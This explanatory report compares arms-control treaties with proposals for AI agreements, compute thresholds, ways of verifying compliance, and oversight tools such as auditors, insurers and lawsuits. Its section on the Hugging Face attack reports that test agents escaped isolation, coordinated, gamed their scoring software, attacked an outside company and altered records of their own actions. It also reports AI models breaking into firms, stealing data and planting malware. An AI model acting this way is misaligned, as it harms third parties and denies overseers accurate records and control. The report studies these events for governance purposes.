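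Checks became much easier after Syria's government fell in December 2024. The OPCW restored the country's rights in July 2026 (Eyon, *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support*, 2026). In August, its teams verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that the old government had not declared (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026). Syria destroyed the first of its old chemical missiles under OPCW supervision in November (Shatta, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*, 2026). Inspectors had doubted for more than a decade that Syria's declaration was complete, but they could not find these weapons while the old government was hiding them.

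### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans members from making or keeping germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. The ban depends on purpose because laboratories need dangerous germs to develop vaccines against them. Each member must apply the ban to companies and scientists in its territory. Nearly 190 states have joined.

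No inspectorate checks that members of the Biological Weapons Convention comply with it. A member that suspects another of a breach can call for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Since the late 1980s members have agreed to exchange yearly reports on matters such as high-security laboratories, but many don't send them. A support unit of about four people collects the reports and has no power to check them.

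The negotiators of the Biological Weapons Convention accepted a treaty without inspections partly because they expected little cheating. President Nixon had already renounced American biological weapons in 1969. His advisers considered them unreliable, and the United States had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had long resisted foreign inspections on its territory.

Soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme and created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation, to develop and produce weapons. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, describes the programme, which employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, among other diseases. Some Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were cheating too, and without inspections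 neither country could show the other that it was complying.

In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson et al., 1994) disproved this by mapping where the victims had been. Most lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant, and animals died further along the same line. American intelligence had suspected an accident at the plant from the start, but the Soviet government denied it for more than a decade. A senior scientist who defected in 1989 revealed the size of the wider Soviet biological weapons programme, and President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

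### Why the verification protocol collapsed

The members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a system of checks in 1995. By 2001 the chairman had produced a 210-page draft that provided for declarations, visits to laboratories and rapid investigations of suspected breaches. In July of that year the United States rejected the draft and the whole approach behind it, and the negotiations ended.

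American officials argued mainly that the checks wouldn't catch a determined cheat and that visits could expose commercial secrets and research on defences against biological attack. The first objection had some force. Making a useful arsenal of nerve gas takes tonnes of chemicals, but a few living germs can multiply into a large supply within days. The same fermenter can make a vaccine or a weapon, and staff can sterilise it before an inspector arrives. When British and American experts visited Biopreparat's laboratories in 1991, they saw large fermenters and a chamber for testing explosives, but their hosts still insisted that the work was peaceful.

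Supporters of the draft replied that imperfect checks would still have made cheating harder, because a state would have had to keep its false declarations consistent with what visitors saw year after year. The pharmaceutical industry also feared for its secrets. Chemical companies had $600 million in exports to protect by supporting their treaty, but drug companies had no comparable exports at stake. In 2022 the members set up a working group that could consider verification again.

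### Which features went with success

The four treaties differ in several ways that might explain their results:

| | Ozone | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Producers** | A few large companies | Few states can make the material | Thousands of plants, but eight states declared weapons | Many laboratories |
| **Substitutes** | Affordable for most uses | Protection by an ally, for some states | Other weapons | Other weapons |
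| **Can outsiders see a breach?** | Usually, in the air | Large plants, but not always secret ones | Declared sites and attacks, but not hidden stocks | Rarely |
| **Cost of staying out** | Lost trade | Lost nuclear trade, except for India | Lost trade in some chemicals | Almost none |
| **Result** | 99.5% phased out | Nine nuclear states | All declared stockpiles destroyed, but attacks in Syria | Huge secret Soviet programme |

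CFCs were easier to control because only a few companies made them, so governments had few producers to persuade or regulate. A small number of producers can't be essential to a treaty's success, though, since the Chemical Weapons Convention covers thousands of plants. Substitutes are not enough by themselves to make a ban work, since the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear warheads and still wanted biological weapons.

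The biological convention also shows that a large membership can be a poor sign of a treaty's success. Almost as many states joined it as joined the chemical convention, even though it had no trade penalties, probably because it required so little of them. Trade penalties matter more when a treaty requires a lot of its members.

Some of the better evidence comes from comparisons within a single treaty, where much else stays the same. Under the ozone treaty, scientists traced some CFC-11 emissions to the region upwind of their monitoring stations but could not trace the rest. Under the nuclear treaty, inspectors who checked only declared material missed Iraq's programme, while those who took samples in North Korea noticed a discrepancy. Detecting it still achieved little, because nobody was willing or able to impose a severe enough penalty in time.

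Four cases can't support a general rule about which feature matters most. Even if we record each of the four features only as present or absent, there are 16 possible combinations, and we have seen at most four. The features also tend to occur together. The biological convention has neither inspections nor a penalty for staying out, so we can't tell which absence did more damage. The outcomes aren't comparable either, since a small leak of CFCs does little harm but a single hidden nuclear weapon could destroy a city.

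States' motives may explain how well these treaties worked as much as the treaties' design does. The United States stood to gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country did, and the great powers had less use for chemical weapons by the 1990s. Good monitoring is also possible without a successful treaty. The sensors built for the 1996 nuclear test ban detected all six of North Korea's tests, although the ban still isn't in force.

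## International agreements on AI

As of December 2026, governments have adopted one treaty written specifically for AI, but it lacks the ratifications it needs to enter into force. They have also agreed to start work on rules for autonomous weapons. Most of their other agreements on AI are declarations, which record intentions but create no legal duties. In November 2024, for example, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons (ITU, *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, 2025), but either government could reverse that policy without breaking a treaty.

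### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union, adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) describes it as the first legally binding treaty of its kind. States that join must ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, from design to decommissioning. They must also assess the systems' risks and offer a legal remedy to people whose rights an AI system has violated. The convention doesn't cover national defence or limit how powerful a model may be, and it creates no inspectorate. The states that join will report on what they have done and discuss it at regular meetings.

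These duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies working for them. For other companies, a state can either apply the convention's principles or address the risks in another suitable way, which leaves it a lot of room. In declarations filed with the Council of Europe, Norway says it will apply the principles to private companies, and the EU says it will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine promises "other appropriate measures" without naming any.

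The convention had 21 signatories by June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). They include the United States, Britain, Japan and Canada, but not China. Only the EU has ratified it, in May 2026, after the European Parliament voted for it by 455 to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The convention takes effect about three months after five parties have ratified it, at least three of them Council of Europe members, according to the encyclopedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU is not a member, so at least three of the four ratifications still needed must come from members.

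Ratifying the convention required little change from the EU because the AI Act already binds companies there. Downs and colleagues would call this a shallow commitment. The convention would require more of a country without an AI law, but that country could choose the looser option for its companies.

### The United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 experts, who don't represent their governments, summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits in a yearly report. The panel covers only non-military AI. It can't inspect a developer or tell a government what to do, but it might help future negotiators agree on how dangerous AI is. Members of the Montreal Protocol tightened their limits on ozone-depleting chemicals partly because they came to accept the same science.

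Governments discuss military AI separately, at a UN arms conference in Geneva. On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of discussion, they agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Experts have two years to write a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The conference works by consensus, so either country could block a treaty. Even a binding text would probably govern how armies use weapons rather than how companies train models.

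### What the main governments want

The American government has rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control" of AI, the Deccan Herald reported when India's prime minister called for a global compact. The United States chaired the G20 group of large economies in 2026, and in September every member endorsed an American text, *The AI Prosperity Compact* (G20, 2026). It presents AI mainly as a source of productivity and growth. The members favour existing regulators over new ones but still differ widely on oversight and safety, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). The accompanying objectives (G20, 2026) are voluntary. China and Russia probably found the compact easy to accept because it required little of them.

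China says it wants international governance centred on the United Nations. In July 2025 its premier proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would probably be based in Shanghai. But China distrusts safety rules that come from America. Shortly before the G20 accord, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster accused the United States of using safety boundaries to assert control over AI and singled out Anthropic, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026).

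The EU prefers binding rules, as its ratification of the convention shows, although it also endorsed the much weaker G20 compact.

Britain will chair the G20 in 2027 and wants a stronger agreement. On November 30 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" based on four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
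- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham worries most that AI may soon be able to improve itself without human direction. Britain's AI Security Institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute will publish details of possible international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

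The announcement does not say whether the Manchester Compact would be legally binding, and the G20 has no means of enforcing it. Britain plans to seek this agreement before introducing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). It will therefore be asking other countries to accept safeguards that British law does not yet require. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), summarising a Politico report, lists among the obstacles American reservations, China's ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable.

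### Proposals to limit training

Researchers have drafted much stricter treaties. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above a computing limit, starting at 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Members would track AI chips, check how their owners use them, and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer. People could still use today's AI. The paper acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

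Other proposals would slow AI development rather than halt it, which supporters call "pacing". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. But in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody has settled what pacing would involve, so supporters can promise benefits it might not deliver and opponents can attack plans that nobody has proposed.

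In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) describe a scheme in which developers would regularly disclose how they divide their computing power, and independent auditors would check the disclosures. Developers would then shift computing power away from making models more capable. In one example, the share used for that work falls from 64 to 19 per cent, while the share used for serving customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping the first share at 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think a year is probably too little to prevent a disaster, and would use it to arrange something more durable.

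Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, has also published a longer-term proposal called Plan A, under which governments would monitor all the large computing clusters and developers would share their algorithmic advances publicly. Plan A starts with an international agreement, but Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest in *How to pace the US frontier* that it may be better to start with American law. They argue that limits on American companies would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer advances to steal.

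Governments can prepare for an AI agreement before they decide whether they want one. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States use its existing AI dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines and verification measures. The institute calls this preparation "option value". The work would require few resources and would not commit either country to slowing AI development.

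### How states could check each other

Training a large model takes a lot of hardware. An H100, an AI chip that Nvidia released in 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. A training run of 10^26 operations therefore needs

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

or about 29,000 chips running for 100 days. With cooling, they would draw roughly 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes. A run of 10^24 operations would need only 290 of these chips, and newer chips do more work each. A stricter limit therefore requires inspectors to keep track of much smaller sites.

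| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaring and counting chips and data centres | A state's total computing power, and gaps between its declarations and sales records | What the chips are doing | Sales records and satellite images exist, but no international register |
| Reporting and inspecting training runs | Runs above a limit, and how developers divide their computing power | Work on undeclared machines | Detailed proposals, but much of the equipment is unbuilt or untested |
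| Inspecting developers | Algorithmic advances, and models that only staff use | Projects outside the developer | Pilots in American companies, but none with foreign inspectors |
| Intelligence | Large undeclared sites, and some secret projects | Small sites, and often a site's purpose | In use, but governments are reluctant to reveal sources |

Treaty inspectors would count AI chips much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium, comparing manufacturers' sales with the chips they find in declared data centres. They would also have to trace the millions of chips already sold, which gets harder every year without a register.

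The full version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that developers log every job run on their chips, including the chip time it used, who ran it, and which model and data it involved. Dean and Larsen consider the basic version of this scheme too weak to verify a slowdown, because developers would be under great pressure to misreport. They estimate that additional measures could allow auditors to limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all a developer's computing power, a company that reported using 15 per cent to improve its models might really be using 21 per cent. This could be accurate enough to confirm a large slowdown but not to enforce an exact cap.

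*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check large computing projects without exposing secrets, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes for whistleblowers. Several of these together would be harder to defeat than any one alone. But engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of the technologies, so a treaty could not yet rely on them.

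Inspecting developers would reveal more than inspecting their chips. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they allocate computing power. Embedded evaluators could check the figures. METR's audit of Anthropic shows that such checks are possible when the company cooperates. But China and the United States would be very unlikely to let each other's inspectors read their best developers' code. Inspectors from third countries might be more acceptable, especially if they reported only whether a developer had complied.

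Governments already use intelligence to monitor one another's AI projects. This doesn't require consent, and it works best for large sites. A data centre that draws hundreds of megawatts is hard to hide from satellites, but an image can't show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Inspections and intelligence are therefore most useful together. A treaty could let inspectors follow up on intelligence by visiting suspicious sites at short notice, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's Additional Protocol does for nuclear sites.

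### Whether a compute threshold can last

Many AI rules apply only when training a model takes more than a set number of computing operations, called a "compute threshold". Thresholds are appealing because a developer knows roughly how many operations a training run will take before it starts, so a government can act before the model exists. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, while the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations.

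On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a threshold of 10^26 training operations would miss many leading models. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had used less than that to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026. Some of those models set new performance benchmarks, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on the threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers since June. The figures are the company's own, but publishing them helps its competitors, and Anthropic expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most other developers.

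Algorithmic progress will erode any fixed threshold. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), put the gain in efficiency at about sixfold a year. If that continues, the computing needed to reach today's level of capability falls as

C(t) = C₀ ÷ 6^t

where C₀ is the number of operations needed today and t is the time in years. A model that needs 10^26 operations now would need about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. It would drop below 10^25 after about 15 months, so cutting a threshold tenfold buys only about 15 months. Even the 10^24 limit in the strict treaty proposal would last only about two and a half years against a model that needs 10^26 today.

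That calculation may be too pessimistic under a treaty. Researchers need computing power to discover and test better algorithms, so limiting it should slow their discoveries. Some improvements also help mainly at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which one technique makes training 4 times as efficient at 10^25 operations but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20. A small secret project might therefore gain less from new algorithms than the sixfold average suggests. But AI systems are doing more of the research, which could speed it up again.

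Within a day of Anthropic's disclosure, people who follow treaty proposals were discussing how it affected those proposals. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called it "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Plan A assumes that developers can safely share algorithms because governments will be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If smaller clusters are enough, sharing the algorithms also helps anyone with an unmonitored cluster. One reader concluded that a pause could not last as long as Plan A's designers thought. Another, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that Anthropic's claim covered only "most" of the year's Claude models, so the strongest ones may still have used more than 10^26. In that case, the threshold could still cover the first dangerous model, though probably not the copies that follow a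 year or two later.

The threshold also applies only to single training runs, while a developer's total use of computing power keeps growing. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is rising about fourfold a year, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Much of that money pays for serving customers. Some pays for research that a limit on single runs would not cover, but that Larsen and Dean's cap on the share of computing power would.

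Another option is to limit what models can do. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Developers would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan likes the measure for research but sees problems with using it as a limit. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, because later training improved them. A limit on loss alone could push developers to do more of that later training, which has its own safety risks. Anthropic would instead test a model's final capabilities and its ability to escape monitoring, and measure how much AI contributes to building its successors.

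Capability tests track the danger more closely than computing power does, but a developer can run them only once a model exists, and rival governments could dispute the scores. A treaty would probably need to use computing power to decide which projects to inspect, and capability tests to decide what a developer may do next. Negotiators would also have to let a technical body lower the computing threshold for inspection without a new round of ratifications. The Montreal Protocol allows its own limits to be lowered without one.

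### Could the United States and China agree?

The hardware supply chain is the best practical reason to think countries could enforce an AI treaty. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC of Taiwan manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's, and the Dutch company ASML is the only one that sells the machines needed to print the most advanced designs. This supply chain is even narrower than the one for CFCs. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap with the United States. Chhabra wanted to use that control to keep America ahead, but treaty members could use it to count chips and cut off supplies to a country that cheated.

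Fear of losing control of AI could also change what each state wants. In the earlier game, a state gained by racing against a restrained rival. Suppose that if either state races, an AI may escape control and harm both, at an expected cost of L to each. Racing against a restrained rival now yields 4 − L instead of 4, and restraint still yields 3 if the rival shows restraint too. If state A thinks B will show restraint with probability p, A should do the same when

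p > 1/L

This is the same condition as for a penalty of size F, so a shared danger has the same effect as a penalty without anyone having to impose it. Both governments acknowledged some danger in the statement on nuclear weapons, and China's AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2025, lists loss of human control as a concern. But a government that estimates L at 0.5 will race whatever it expects its rival to do, and leaders may be slow to accept a higher estimate while AI is making their countries richer.

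The first argument against a treaty is AI's military value. AI can help an army choose targets, plan operations and break into computers, so the advantage from racing may be much larger than it is in the game. Biological weapons were easier for President Nixon to give up because his advisers thought them unreliable, but generals have no similar reason to give up AI. A treaty could leave most military uses alone and limit only the training of new frontier models, but armies will want those models next.

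Unequal computing power makes an agreement between the United States and China harder to reach. The United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that it can therefore slow down without losing its lead, which depends more on chips than on a few months of research. China could refuse a treaty that froze each country's stock of chips, because the treaty would lock in its disadvantage. A common limit on how capable new models may be would look fairer to China, because American developers would reach it first. But Parrack also considers whether China might pull ahead under such a limit, perhaps by pooling its computing power or because export controls fail.

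AI chips are also dual-use, far more so than enriched uranium. The same chip can be used to train a dangerous model, answer a student's question or help design a drug, so governments can't ban the hardware. A treaty could instead cover how the chips are used. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors check what companies do with the thousands of tonnes of dangerous chemicals they use legally. Auditors could check AI developers in the same way through logs of how they use computing power, provided the auditors could trust the logs.

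Copying is the hardest problem for a treaty to solve. Training a frontier model is very expensive, but anyone who steals or downloads the finished files can have the same model for almost nothing. A rival can also train a cheaper model on a better one's answers, a method called distillation. A treaty could require stronger security for new models and restrict their publication, but it can't recall the models already on people's computers. Lifland and colleagues are right that if the leading developer moves more slowly, others have less to copy. Running a stolen model at scale also takes many chips, so counting chips would still limit what a large secret project could do, though it would do little to stop a small group that needs only one copy.

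## How the tools compare and how far they depend on statute

OpenAI is already subject to most of these tools. A foundation appoints its directors, outside assessors study its models, insurers cover part of its liability, and the company has signed the Joint Commitment at the White House. The table compares each tool with California's SB 53 on five points.

| | What can it find out? | Who decides? | Whom does it bind? | What does a breach cost? | Who can abolish it? |
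|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 53** | Incidents that developers must report | Attorney General and courts | Every developer above the threshold | Civil penalties | California's legislature, or Congress |
| **Oversight board** | What the company shares | Board members | One company | Damages, bad publicity | The company, by ending the funding |
| **Trust or foundation** | Most company records, on request | Directors it elects | One company | Directors and executives can lose their jobs | Anthropic: founders and employees together. OpenAI: the Foundation's own board |
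| **Standards body** | Members' reports, sometimes inspections | People the members appoint | Members | Embarrassment, expulsion | The members |
| **Auditor** | What its contract allows, which may be a lot | Nobody, since it only reports | Its clients | A critical report | The developer, by withdrawing access |
| **Liability insurer** | Application answers, inspections | Underwriters | Policyholders | Higher premiums, rejected claims | Either side, at renewal |
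| **Buyers and investors** | Ratings, filings, answers to their questions | Each buyer or investor | Companies that want their money | Lost sales or capital | Each buyer or investor |
| **Treaty** | Declarations, inspections, intelligence | Governments | States that join | Sanctions, if other states agree | Any member can usually leave after notice |

The people who know most about a developer rarely have much power over it. An embedded auditor may learn more than any other outsider but can only report what it finds. Large customers can cost a developer billions of dollars, but they know little beyond public ratings and what the company tells them. OpenAI's Foundation comes closest to having both knowledge and power, because its safety committee can halt a release and will receive at least one assessor's full report.

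The other large difference is coverage. A statute binds domestic developers whether or not they agree to it, and a treaty can reach companies only through such a law. Developers can avoid or leave the other arrangements, although leaving may be expensive.

Most of the tools rely on statutes such as corporate law, charity law and the ban on deceptive business practices, which legislators wrote for other purposes. Licensing independent verification organizations (IVOs) or making insurance compulsory would require a new statute.

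### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in an isolated environment, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they looked for ways to fool the software that scored the test. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring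 worked, and some recognised that this was outside their assigned task. Some also made small changes to the records of their own actions. Most of the activity came from an internal model. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 per cent, according to the summary Greenblatt (2026) published under the same title.

No outside tool prevented the attack. SB 53 had been in force for six months, but Anthropic's Sam McCandlish has suggested that the law's computing threshold excluded the incident. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee had the broadest authority, but nobody has said publicly whether it knew about the warning signs in June.

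Whether another tool would have done better is conjecture. OpenAI says agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, so an embedded evaluator would have had about two months to notice one. An insurer could have required stronger isolation as a condition of cover, but the terms of OpenAI's policies aren't public. The Standards Authority did not exist yet. Customers didn't know about the tests, so they could not object to them. Treaty inspectors who counted chips would have seen nothing unusual.

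The attack began on July 11, and much of the activity ended the next day, when many of the agents' runs stopped. A trustee or an underwriter could hardly have intervened in that time. Hugging Face's security team noticed suspicious activity, and OpenAI says it did too, according to *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026). Outsiders could have helped that quickly only through rules made beforehand, such as a requirement that monitoring software stop a test automatically. Even that might not be enough, since researchers expect that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve, according to *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026).

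The documented effects came afterwards. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, slowed its training and later let in four outside assessors. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. The models stole data in one case and planted malware in another, and nobody detected the break-ins at the time.

Freedman and Hadfield argue that the public knows about these failures only because the companies chose to reveal them. This is more clearly true of Anthropic's break-ins than of OpenAI's, since Hugging Face could have announced the attack itself. Freedman and Hadfield want licensed IVOs, an idea both have long promoted. Mackenzie Arnold of the legal research group LawAI wants the law to require developers to report incidents and to give the government the power to investigate serious ones.

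The METR investigation shows why a power to investigate would matter. OpenAI let the researchers return twice and gave them more than a thousand records of agents' actions and reasoning. But OpenAI defined the scope, which left out whether its safeguards worked, how far the breach extended and whether its planned remedies were adequate. It could also remove non-public information from the report, and it gave METR about $400,000 worth of free model use.

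Wijk and colleagues also disclosed that they knew a damaging report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in, and that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. According to The Decoder, METR has since said that a thorough investigation would require running the models involved, reading complete records, interviewing staff and searching the training data. A developer can grant all of that voluntarily, but only a legal power could compel one that refused.

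California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating OpenAI after the Hugging Face hack and sued the company on November 16. He accuses it of knowingly developing advanced models without necessary safeguards and of misleading the public about safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He calls OpenAI a public nuisance and wants a judge to change its practices and take any profits from the risky ones. The state says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has identified. Public nuisance is a very old legal doctrine, so the case may show how far a state can act against a developer without an AI statute.

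### Whether voluntary schemes forestall law

Companies often adopt voluntary limits when legislators are considering a law. Critics worry that these limits remove the demand for the law. Defenders think legislators can build on them, and that companies take voluntary schemes seriously because a law might follow.

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) models the critics' worry as a three-stage game. Firms first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to take on the expense of organising and lobbying for stricter rules. If they do, firms lobby against them. Finally, the firms produce their goods under the resulting rules.

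A simplified example with invented numbers shows how firms can forestall a law. Suppose a law would be worth 100 to consumers, but lobbying for it would cost them 30. Firms can head off the lobbying with voluntary cuts worth slightly more than 70. Consumers are no worse off, because they save the cost of lobbying, but they get less protection than the law would have given them. If lobbying cost more than 100, the firms would not need to do anything. If it cost only 5, they would have to offer more than 95 and might prefer to fight the law.

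Maxwell and colleagues conclude that firms and consumers can both be better off when voluntary action forestalls a law than when they fight over it politically. This holds when lobbying by one side has little effect on how well the other side's lobbying works. The model also assumes that firms can't reverse their voluntary cuts in pollution. AI developers can reverse their commitments, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to hold back models that lacked adequate safeguards. If the public stops campaigning for a law in return for a promise that the company later drops, it is left without the protection of either.

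The paper's evidence supports the defenders at least as much as the critics. US releases of 17 toxic chemicals fell by 40 per cent between 1987 and 1992, although no regulation required the cuts. Releases were lower in states where more people belonged to conservation groups. The paper treats higher membership as a sign that regulation was more likely, and adjusts for the possibility that pollution itself led people to join. Firms seem to respond to the threat of a law, but the data don't show that these cuts prevented one.

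Malhotra, Monin and Tomz tested that second step in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), using experiments with voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict environmental regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. The joint AI pledges that best protect careful developers from careless rivals may therefore also weaken support for a law the most.

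Political scientists describe the defenders' view as self-regulation in the "shadow of hierarchy", meaning that the state could impose its own rules if the voluntary ones fail. Adrienne Héritier and Sandra Eckert applied the idea to European industry in 2008. The fall in toxic releases is consistent with this idea, but joining a voluntary scheme may add little to the effect of the threat. Over roughly the same period, members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme improved more slowly than non-members.

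SB 53 built on voluntary work by requiring the safety frameworks that the main AI developers were already publishing. It is harder to tell whether voluntary pledges have prevented a law. Members of Congress were still promoting three major bills two months after the White House accord. None has passed, but the president already opposed strict regulation.

The two views are compatible, because the threat of legislation can make companies act, which can then weaken the threat. Legislators could guard against this by passing a law that takes effect on a fixed date unless the voluntary scheme has met stated targets by then.

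### The June 2026 executive order

On June 2, 2026, President Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary review of powerful AI models. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, allows developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking ability. One clause states that nothing in this part of the order authorises compulsory licensing. Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully have imposed licensing without an existing statute or a new one from Congress.

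Ten days later, the Commerce Department used an existing statute to require an export licence before any foreign person could use Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered even foreign staff at Anthropic's American offices. Anthropic couldn't block only foreign users at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

The directive's legal basis was doubtful. The Commerce Department relied on a 2018 export control law, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), but it had never treated a model itself as controlled technology. It had also advised companies for years that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and a bill to give it power over remote access was still before Congress. One of Anthropic's customers, which had employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. S&P Global (2026) reported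 that a senior Commerce official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and were not required to.

On June 26 the Commerce Department let certain approved organisations use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the department noted in its letter Anthropic's promise to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". The government lifted the export controls on both models on June 30, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

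On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. The company said it didn't believe such a process should "become the long-term default" (RANE, 2026). The administration cleared a broad launch by July 8 (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). But a White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't approve private companies' releases (ChinaTechNews, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

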